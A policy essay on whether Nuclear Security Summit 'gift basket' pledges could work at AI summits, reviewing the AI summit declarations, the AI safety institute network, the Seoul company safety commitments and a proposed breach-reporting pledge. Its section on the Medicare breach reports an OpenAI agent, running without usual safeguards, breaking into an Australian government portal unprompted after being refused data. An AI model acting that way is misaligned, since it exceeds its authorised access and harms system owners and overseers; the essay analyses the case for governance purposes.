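Critics of self-selection mainly object that it lets unwilling states off too easily. Cann and colleagues warned in 2014 that it risked "allowing less-motivated countries to fall through the cracks", and repeated the warning a year later. A government that opposes a paragraph in a communiqué has to keep defending its objection to more than fifty other governments. Once the chairman moves the proposal into a gift basket, that government no longer has to explain itself, and the supporters have less reason to keep pressing. De Klerk's way of sorting proposals in 2014 had roughly this effect.

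There is a little evidence that gift baskets displaced general commitments. Loukianova notes that of the first three summits, only the 2010 summit produced a work plan for all participants. It was also the only one of the three without gift baskets. But this may be a coincidence, since the 2012 communiqué added dates to the existing plan, and the participants adopted five new action plans in 2016.

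The usual reply is that consensus had already failed to bind the unwilling states, so gift baskets took little pressure off them. Several episodes support this:

- American officials wanted the 2016 communiqué to include the principle that leaders cannot delegate their responsibility for nuclear security. According to Tobey, the negotiators reduced this to "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility".
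- The 2012 communiqué set a target of late 2013 for voluntary steps on HEU and of 2014 for bringing the treaty amendment into force. Participants had not fully met either by 2015, Loukianova reports.
- Disagreement over disarmament prevented consensus on that communiqué until the final days before the summit, according to CSIS.

The holdouts are therefore unlikely to have accepted much stronger general commitments without gift baskets. Matchett (2018), who interviewed several of the diplomats involved, argues that the consensus commitments were already "highly general", and that gift baskets reduced the influence of spoilers by letting willing states go ahead. The general text also continued to develop after gift baskets appeared. In 2014, for example, all participants accepted language encouraging states to keep their stocks of separated plutonium to a minimum.

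The reply is less convincing on military material. The 2010 communiqué was vague, but in it every nuclear-armed participant accepted that states are responsible for securing all their nuclear material, including the material in weapons. The later gift basket "In larger security" went further and called for regular accounts of how states secure this material, but none of the nuclear-armed participants signed it, so it covered only states without nuclear weapons. A gift basket is a poor substitute for a general agreement when its purpose depends on states that won't join.

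The summits damaged later negotiations at the IAEA, mostly through resentment over the invitations. Matchett quotes officials who worked on one of the circulars as reporting "hesitation by some countries" because it came from the summits. When Norway invited governments to its 2018 symposium on HEU, its foreign minister assured them that taking part did not mean accepting all the principles in Norway's circular.

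Matchett also compares invited and uninvited members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Egypt and Brazil, which were invited, avoided strong criticism of the summits, while uninvited members led it. Both groups had similar views on disarmament, so exclusion probably explains much of the difference, although the organisers may also have avoided inviting the harshest critics.

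Much of this resentment was avoidable. Holgate told Matchett that only about ten more states would have come if the invitations had been entirely open. The main drawback would have been that every newcomer, possibly including Cuba or Iran, would have had to agree to the communiqué.

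## Joint statements by groups of states at AI summits

In February 2026 Cuba and Iran endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as did the United States, China and Russia. It was the fourth in a series of summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

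The series began with the severe harm that "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, might do. It has since moved on to broader subjects, partly because each host has so much freedom. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) points out that the summits have no formal structure and rely heavily on the host to organise them and secure commitments. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to safety, Paris added the future of work and culture, and New Delhi concentrated on using AI for economic and social development. Geneva's motto will be "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

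At AI summits, governments have signed general declarations that the hosts offered to every participant, and a few statements written for a smaller group. Only the small-group statements resemble gift baskets.

### General declarations and who refused them

At the Nuclear Security Summits, one determined objector could keep a paragraph out of the communiqué. Hosts of AI summits have published declarations with the names of those who accepted them, even when important participants refused. The figures below for Bletchley Park and Paris come from *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the Seoul figure comes from Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).

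| Summit | General text | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 participants, including the United States, China, India and the European Union |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ministerial Statement | 27 states and the European Union |
| Paris, 2025 | Summit statement | More than 60 participants, but not the United States or the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 89 states, the European Union and a UN agency |

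In Seoul, the ministers set themselves the task of identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. The New Delhi Declaration, two summits later, contains no such thresholds.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the two refusals in Paris to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The American government also warned that regulation could hold back innovation. Its absence mattered more than one missing signature out of 60 would suggest. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. On those figures, the Paris signatories together had at most a quarter of that computing power.

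Eighty-nine states and two international organisations have joined the New Delhi declaration. Published totals range from 86 to 91, mainly because governments kept joining after the summit. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and the two organisations, or 88 in all, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the next three days, bringing the total to 91, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports. The AI Impact Summit (2026) list on an Indian embassy's website has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not yet the other two. The two organisations on it are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed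 at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the European Union, omitting only the UN agency.

The United States signed the declaration despite its opposition to global governance of AI. The day before India released the text, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that India held the text back for a day to collect more signatures. The wording had also become easier for the United States to accept, as it does not include the words "inclusive", "sustainable" or "safety". *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the declaration also omits frontier AI, unlike the texts from Bletchley Park and Seoul.

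Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, took the American signature as evidence that companies approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was more positive and thought it important that there were any commitments at all. Kak seems closer to right about this text, since it is hard to find anything in it that would require a government to act differently.

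### The Seoul Statement of Intent and its network

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is the nearest thing to a gift basket at the AI summits. Leaders of ten states and the European Union agreed to it on 21 May 2024. The states were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

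The statement that leaders attached to the Seoul Declaration at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) differs from a gift basket in two ways. The same leaders adopted both texts, so the group did not go further than the declaration. The statement also included no procedure for other governments to sign. China did not join the Seoul Declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), although it had signed at Bletchley Park and would sign again in Paris.

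With only 11 signatories, the Statement covered at least three quarters of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate, because the United States was one of them. The text itself was cautious. The leaders stated their "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, and listed steps that "may include":

- sharing information about models, including their capabilities and risks;
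- monitoring harm and safety incidents;
- exchanging tests and data sets, or creating them together;
- setting up shared technical resources.

Governments used the same "may include" wording in the gift baskets on smuggling and insider threats. The leaders in Seoul set no deadline either, but they stated an ambition to develop an international network, and an outsider could check whether they had developed one.

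They achieved that exactly six months later, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco. Its members are government bodies that test advanced AI systems or study their risks, one each from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. Kenya had not signed the Statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not join in their own right, though the Commission represents the whole European Union.

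The institutes planned to research the risks of advanced AI, work on common practices for testing it and shared ways of interpreting the results, and help countries with less expertise. They qualified nearly all of these plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" and gave no dates.

A year later, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the United Kingdom taking over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and stresses that public trust is vital for AI adoption. There was probably a political reason too, since the British and American institutes had removed "safety" from their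 names earlier that year, becoming the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The network narrowed its programme when it changed its name. Testing had been one of its four areas of work, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network as having "re-focused" on the science of testing. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the same ten members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine-learning conference.

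By then they had finished their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), about 20 months after the launch. A large language model is the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, and an automated evaluation gives it a large set of tasks and scores the answers by computer. The guidance takes an evaluator through the process:

1. Decide what the test is meant to find out, and choose suitable tasks.
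2. Fix the settings and the scoring rules, so that others can compare their results.
3. Try different ways of getting the model to do its best.
4. Keep proper logs of the test and look for errors in it.

The second and third steps matter most for cooperation between governments. Two institutes that test the same model with different settings may get quite different scores. A model can also fail a task because the tester phrased the question badly or did not provide a tool it needed. The tester may then wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

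This is useful technical work, and some of it might not have happened without the network. But the United States was already drafting much the same thing, and the finished document builds on an American one. NIST (2026), the American standards institute that houses CAISI, wrote that the network's preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including draft guidance on automated testing. NIST also said that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, so the American government evidently expected to benefit from taking part.

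The guidance is aimed at independent evaluators and does not oblige any company to let them test a model. Companies arrange access with individual governments. CAISI, for example, signed agreements on pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The other nine members have no right to the results of those tests. The Statement's ideas on sharing information about models and monitoring incidents have led to much less than its ideas on testing.

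After Seoul, the members planned to work on AI agents next, which carry out long tasks on their own. They are also publishing separately. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems instead of models alone, and France's wrote about what to test first when money is short. Canada's argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible, but withhold details that could help somebody build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards.

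### Voluntary initiatives in Paris and New Delhi

The hosts in Paris and New Delhi also launched initiatives on particular subjects. In Paris, France and two UN agencies started a Coalition for Sustainable AI to reduce AI's environmental impact. Only about a dozen of its roughly 90 founding members were states, and many of the others were companies. Governments that joined did not take on individual targets or deadlines, so there is nothing to measure their performance against.

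In New Delhi, the participants grouped their initiatives under seven themes:

| Initiative | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | A framework for wider access to basic AI resources |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Successful uses of AI for other regions to copy |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools, benchmarks and best practices on security and trust |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Links between research institutions |
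| Platform on social empowerment | An exchange of lessons on widening access to services |
| Reskilling principles and workforce playbook | Guidance on training workers |
| Principles and playbook on resilient and efficient AI | Guidance on energy use and infrastructure |

The declaration names no members for any of these initiatives, assigns no tasks to states and sets no dates. In most cases the 89 states only "take note of" the initiative, so a state could endorse the declaration without joining the initiative or acting on it. Even the loosest nuclear pledges usually called for a little more, such as one action from a list.

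Several of the initiatives are collections of material that can be used without joining anything, and the science network is for institutions, so states would not be its members. The number of subscribers would therefore be a poor measure of these initiatives. It would be better to count the governments or laboratories that had used the material. No such figures seem to have appeared since the summit, nor any report on what individual states have done.

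### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made much more precise promises than governments did. Some had already agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that three of the four firms concerned had not given access by April 2024.

In Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 firms had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. Each firm promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how it would handle severe risks. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

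In its framework, each firm was supposed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not keep them below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each firm chose its own thresholds, could revise its approach later if it publicly explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive details.

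The promise had a deadline and a product that anyone could look for, so outsiders could check it easily. The Midas Project (2025), an American non-profit group that monitors AI companies, did so when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the result:

| Result in February 2025 | Firms, out of 16 |
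|---|---|
| Complied fully | 6 |
| Complied partly | 4 |
| Fell short | 6 |

A firm could comply fully without having a good framework. The Midas Project also graded the quality of the firms' frameworks, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus. It found the risk thresholds vague at every firm, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

MLex (2025) reports that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the signatories on 7 February, three days before the deadline. An update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) confirms the date.

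Of these 20 firms, 12 had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts IBM and Samsung as failures too, for a total of eight of the 20 firms, including all three from China.

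The deadline probably sped up some of the frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that firms announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year they were due. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the commitments drew on these. For those three firms, the pledge largely described what they were already doing, much like the 2014 statement by countries free of highly enriched uranium.

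*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of the documents, scored all 12 against 65 criteria taken mostly from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian firm, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A firm that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have scored much higher without devising new practices.

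Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. Their scores also cover only what firms wrote down, and a firm may be more or less careful in practice. Their most worrying finding is that most firms use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like halting development, and leave it unclear who would decide. Some frameworks had also become weaker in revision without a clear justification, although the Seoul text allows changes only if the firm gives its reasons. Revisions are also frequent. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its framework in 2026, from 3.0 to 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

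The European Union and California have since built on the voluntary promise. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires a framework. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. What counts as a violation remains unclear, and vague wording makes violations harder to prove.

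The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the newest comparison of the firms themselves. It grades their safety work in general, not their compliance with the Seoul text. Anthropic came first, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Two signatories, xAI and Mistral AI, received failing grades, although xAI had published a framework.

Companies signed a new, milder set of commitments in New Delhi. They agreed to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages and settings. As IAPS points out, they did not repeat the Seoul promises on thresholds or on holding back a dangerous model.

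### Group pledges outside the series

Since the New Delhi summit, governments have mostly made their group pledges on AI elsewhere. At the US State Department's Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a "pro-growth approach" to AI. The statement expresses a shared attitude more than a commitment to specific action.

Pax Silica itself is closer to a gift basket. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of computer chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at the June summit, bringing the total to 24. The United States is paying for some of the follow-up. In July it invited bids for projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, starting with one to test a system in Panama's ports for speeding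 up shipments of chips and minerals.

China has recruited a group of its own. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. The agreement goes further than a joint statement because the organization would be a permanent body, probably based in Shanghai.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that same month, was open to all 193 UN members. Switzerland spoke there for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group that promotes human rights on the internet. They called for AI to be "firmly anchored" in human rights, but did not pledge any action of their own.

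## Whether such pledges suit AI summits

None of these texts is quite a gift basket, and writers on AI have hardly discussed whether governments should try one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an AI version of the IAEA, and others look at arms control treaties or early plans for international control of atomic energy. The review never mentions the Nuclear Security Summits. The case for AI gift baskets therefore has to rest on general arguments for smaller groups of states.

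### The case for smaller groups

The case for such pledges at AI summits is that declarations everybody can accept have become vague, some governments want to do more, a smaller group could agree on more, and others might join later.

There is good evidence that AI summit declarations are vague. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, critics found the New Delhi Declaration too generic to protect the public. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that a British government spokesperson criticised the Paris statement a year earlier for lacking "practical clarity on global governance" and not dealing well enough with harder questions about national security. But the first declarations did not oblige anybody to do much either, and the main change in the later ones is that they have lost their focus on severe risks.

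Some governments seem to want more. Part of Britain's complaint in Paris was that the text did too little. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* identifies the potential for a British and European "AI risk management bloc". Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes countries looking for partners to help them develop AI safely and without depending on the United States or China. It also says that political appetite for global cooperation is waning, and governments that want more in principle may still refuse a promise that requires them to give something up.

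Chatham House argues that the New Delhi summit had too many participants and subjects to make real progress. It recommends working out solutions in smaller settings and later extending them at large gatherings, which it calls "splintering to scale". Most of its examples are regional meetings or meetings of scientists and other experts, so it does not directly argue for joint pledges by governments. A gift basket could connect the two stages if a few governments used it to adopt what the experts had worked out.

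Velasco and colleagues propose dividing the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the most capable AI systems, and its members might be 15 states and the European Union, chosen by criteria such as their AI capabilities and the companies under their jurisdiction. Leading companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would deal with using AI in the public interest and would be open to many more countries. The Bletchley Park summit already worked a little like this. All 28 participants agreed to the declaration on the first day, and a smaller group agreed to a further statement on safety testing on the second.

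That is only limited evidence that Track 1 would work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the smaller group consisted mainly of American allies, whereas Track 1 would include both the United States and China. A group of 16 that includes the two main rivals may find it harder to agree than 40 willing states without them. Gift baskets could still fit in if lead states used Track 1 to present drafts and look for support.

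The weakest premise is that other states will join later. Most nuclear pledges gained few subscribers after the last summit, and Chatham House gives no example of an AI agreement that started small and spread. Poor relations between governments can also hinder cooperation. CSIS points out that Russia ended nuclear security cooperation with the United States after the two fell out over Ukraine in 2014, and argues that summits had made it more likely that a dispute on one subject would disrupt cooperation on another. Belfield expects similar problems with China over AI, because of general hostility, American controls on chip exports and fears of espionage. CSIS advises future summits to share the leadership with countries that are not traditional American allies, which a state leading an AI pledge could easily do.

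### Few countries have leading developers

Better protection of uranium helps the country that provides it, whatever its neighbours do. Many AI pledges lack this advantage, because a model from a country that has not signed can reach people and computers everywhere through the internet.

The 20 companies that accepted the Seoul commitments are a reasonable list of developers to start from, though several of them are well behind the leaders. This is how they divide by headquarters:

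| Home country | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 11 |
| China | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI | 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | 1 |

The list leaves out some important Chinese developers that did not sign in Seoul. The last column below adds three of them: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

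| Home countries that join a pledge | Of the 20 Seoul companies | Of 23, with three more from China |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 20 (100%) | 23 (100%) |
| All except China | 17 (85%) | 17 (74%) |
| All except the United States | 9 (45%) | 12 (52%) |
| All except both | 6 (30%) | 6 (26%) |

Without the United States and China, a pledge would therefore cover between a quarter and a third of these developers. That share overstates the pledge's reach, because Cohere and OpenAI each count as one developer. The UN panel estimates that only about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is outside the two countries. The United Kingdom and the whole European Union together are home to only one company on the list, Mistral AI, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

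Because of this concentration, Leicht expects in *What AI Summits Are For* that America and China will govern the technology themselves for the foreseeable future and resist any outside attempt to control its pace. Leicht argues that other governments should accept this and use the summits to work on their own strategies, share information and make narrow deals.

Some pledges can be useful without controlling what happens in America or China. Whatever those two powers do, a government can test models before its own ministries use them, or appoint an office to receive warnings about AI incidents. Governments that are large customers can also set terms for developers. If several refused to buy from developers that withheld safety information, an American company would have a reason to provide it even if the US government hadn't signed the pledge.

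Belfield suggests another source of influence, the supply of chips. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. The American export controls depend on help from Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, so a small group could in theory have a lot of power. But these governments joined the controls partly because of their ties to the United States, and they are unlikely to use chips to put pressure on it.

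Gift baskets don't help much with a promise to stop developing a dangerous model. A company or country that carries on while others stop may gain a large advantage, so it has a reason to cheat that hardly exists in nuclear security. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security agreements and concludes that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. Like gift baskets, the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in violation of it until defectors revealed the programme.

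### Companies control the systems

A government can promise to return the uranium from its own research reactor to the country that supplied it, but it cannot promise what a private AI company will do. It can only promise to regulate the company or make requests of it.

Regulation takes longer and may fail at home. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris, What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* draws this lesson from the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, whose negotiators misjudged whether their own countries would ratify it. A gift basket needs no ratification, but if keeping the promise requires a new law, the government must still get it through the legislature. Asking companies is much quicker, but they can agree and then do little. Most of those that promised access for testing at Bletchley Park had done little about it by the following April.

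Private ownership arguably makes the task easier in one way, because there are so few companies. Belfield thinks governance of the most advanced AI could focus on the five to ten largest. The companies can also sign pledges themselves. Velasco and colleagues call the Seoul commitments the first genuinely global agreement among such a wide range of advanced AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of other major AI firms appealed to the United Nations for regulation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The speech did not commit the companies to anything, but it would be awkward for them to reject a modest rule a few months later.

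An AI gift basket could therefore have two parts. Companies would promise to take certain actions, and their governments would promise to make those actions legally required by a set date. Governments that expect difficulty passing such a law could instead write the requirement into their own contracts with AI companies, which usually doesn't take new legislation. The nuclear pledge on medical isotopes also combined action by a few companies with pressure from a law.

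### Little guidance to adopt

The signatories of the 2014 pledge on IAEA guidance could adopt existing standards. AI has no equivalent standards, since the testing network's first joint guidance is recent and narrow. Hatz finds that scholars often point to a more basic difference, that governments do not agree about the risks of AI the way they agreed about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

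Belfield answers that the IAEA did not start with complete standards either. Its first safeguards, which check that civilian nuclear material is not going into weapons, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It took 13 years from the agency's founding to agree on a model for inspections. Belfield also expects testing to reduce the disagreement about risk, because it produces evidence of what a model can do. If the government testing institutes agree on how to run a particular test, and each country then uses that method in its own rules, they have in effect created a standard.

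This reply is persuasive about testing methods, on which the institutes have begun work, but less so about how much risk is acceptable. Two governments can read the same test result and disagree about whether the company should release the model.

A group of states could also adopt an existing scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five levels of security against the theft of an AI model, from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and its own insiders, and one at SL5 should withstand the most capable states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3. Governments could promise to require SL3 of their developers by a given year and a higher level later. This would be much more specific than most nuclear pledges. But RAND is a private body in one country, so China and some others might not accept its scale as neutral. Somebody would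 also have to inspect the companies to find out which level they had reached.

### Models change faster than summits meet

The Geneva summit comes sixteen months after the New Delhi summit of February 2026, and much has already happened since New Delhi. In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government system, the first known case of its kind in Australia. In September OpenAI announced a new framework for disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. Companies have also kept revising their safety frameworks, so a summit text that relied on the February versions might already need revision.

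Fixed numbers also go out of date. Belfield describes how several governments applied extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, often 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This threshold was meant to rise over time so that it still covered only the largest models. A gift basket that fixed it at 10<sup>26</sup> would soon cover too many models, and it would miss any dangerous model that needed less computing.

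Velasco and colleagues would deal with this by holding smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts between the yearly summits, which could check progress on earlier promises and respond to new developments. The idea is reasonable, but it will not help much if the summits are 16 months apart and nobody organises the meetings in between.

Gift baskets are easier to revise than agreements that need consensus, because their subscribers can change the text without asking anyone else. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology. It makes decisions by consensus, and Russia has faced accusations of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists. The United States and its partners revised the insider pledge without needing consensus in 2024, but this was more than seven years after the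 original, and fewer than half of the subscribers endorsed the new part.

Pledges that do not depend on what the newest model can do would help more. A pledge to "test every model for its ability to help with cyber attacks, using method X" will need regular updating, but a pledge to "tell a foreign government within three days if your agent has broken into its computers" should make sense for many years.

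### The Medicare breach

An Australian case shows how such a promise might work. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was carrying out a task that involved research on medical spending. The company was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and messages that the government released in November. (ABC News dates the breach to 18 July, but the documents put it in June.)

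The direct harm was small. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". But nobody had asked the agent to break in, and the Australian security agencies had not noticed the breach. OpenAI later said its models had also been active on systems linked to three other public bodies, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

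It took about three months for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed a warning to the public address for reporting security problems to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the email a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government was not confident that it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. The prime minister,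 Anthony Albanese, called the way OpenAI notified the government "unacceptable".

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks without telling anyone in the Australian government. The government then lost more than a week, partly because the warning went to the wrong place.

### A pledge to report such breaches

Here is how a gift basket on the subject could look. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

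| Element | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Lead state | Australia, with Brazil as co-leader |
| Promise | Each subscriber makes sure that developers based there warn the affected government within 72 hours of learning that one of their AI agents has entered a computer system abroad without permission |
| Subscribers without leading developers | They put the same duty into their own contracts with foreign AI companies |
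| Deadline | Signature at the Geneva summit in June 2027, contact points open within 30 days, and the duty in force by 31 December 2027 |
| Contact point | One national office that answers the telephone day and night, on a list kept by the lead state, which tests every number twice a year |
| First report | One page: which system, when, how the agent got in, what it took or changed, whether the weakness is still open, and whom to call at the company |
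| Later reports | A fuller account of each case after 30 days, and a yearly public count of warnings sent and received, with the usual delay |
| Joining | Any state may join by sending the lead state a letter that names its contact point and explains how it will bind its developers or suppliers. Nobody else has to agree |

Australia is the natural leader because it has been through such a case and has an AI safety institute. It also hopes to pass a law on AI safety in 2027, so it could promise something it was already preparing. Brazil is not a close American ally, and Chatham House lists it among states good at building consensus. The lead states would first have to check which breaches companies must already report under existing law.

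Developers should warn all affected governments, including those that have not joined, because an open weakness in a hospital or power station is dangerous whoever owns it. Subscribers would still gain a tested contact point and receive the fuller account.

In the June 2026 breach, this duty would have required OpenAI to send its warning by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before its actual email. With a proper contact point, the prime minister's office could have known the same day, about five weeks earlier than it did. But OpenAI would still have taken up to 54 days to notice the breach. To shorten that, the pledge would also have to require developers to review the activity of agents with internet access within, say, 14 days, which would have made the warning due by 6 July. Companies would find this much more burdensome, so it might be better to leave it for a later revision.

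The 72-hour limit also leaves unclear when a company "learned" of a breach. A company could leave an alert in a queue and count the 72 hours only from when a manager read it. The limit should therefore run from when anyone at the company first had good reason to suspect a breach.

### Who would probably refuse

The United States would probably not sign the promise as it stands. Its delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI outright. Tanner and colleagues describe federal policy in summer 2026 as voluntary and focused on adoption and security. The focus on security gives the lead state some hope, because American systems are targets too and Washington might want warnings about foreign agents. The United States might accept a version in which it only encourages its companies to give notice.

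China would probably refuse as well. A report that a Chinese agent had entered a foreign government's computers might look like a confession of state hacking, even if the agent had acted without orders. Russia would have the same worry. The text would have to exclude operations that a government had ordered, since no state with an intelligence service would sign otherwise. But that exclusion would let a government keep quiet about an embarrassing accident by treating it as a secret operation.

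Companies might be reluctant too, because a warning can be used against them. An Australian inquiry was due to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Subscribers could promise to count prompt notice in a company's favour without ruling out prosecution.

The pledge would be much weaker without the United States, but it would still have some value. Eleven of the 20 Seoul companies are American, and subscribers could bind them only through contracts or conditions for selling in their markets. OpenAI's response to the breach suggests that this can work. The company apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. It also promised to create an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A company that made these concessions to one government after a breach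 might well accept a notification clause from 30 governments in advance.

Anyone on the list could check the pledge's contact points by calling them. A missing warning would be much harder to notice, because the country that should have received it may not know of the problem, just as Australia's own agencies had not detected the breach. Outsiders would mostly learn of failures late, when a company admitted them or an employee talked.

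### Which AI pledges fit the method

Whether a pledge suits a gift basket depends on how much its signatories would gain if the United States and China stayed out, and on whether anybody could tell that a signatory had kept the pledge.

| Kind of pledge | Value without the United States and China | What outsiders could check | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact points and warnings of breaches | Moderate | Contact points easily, missing warnings rarely | Good |
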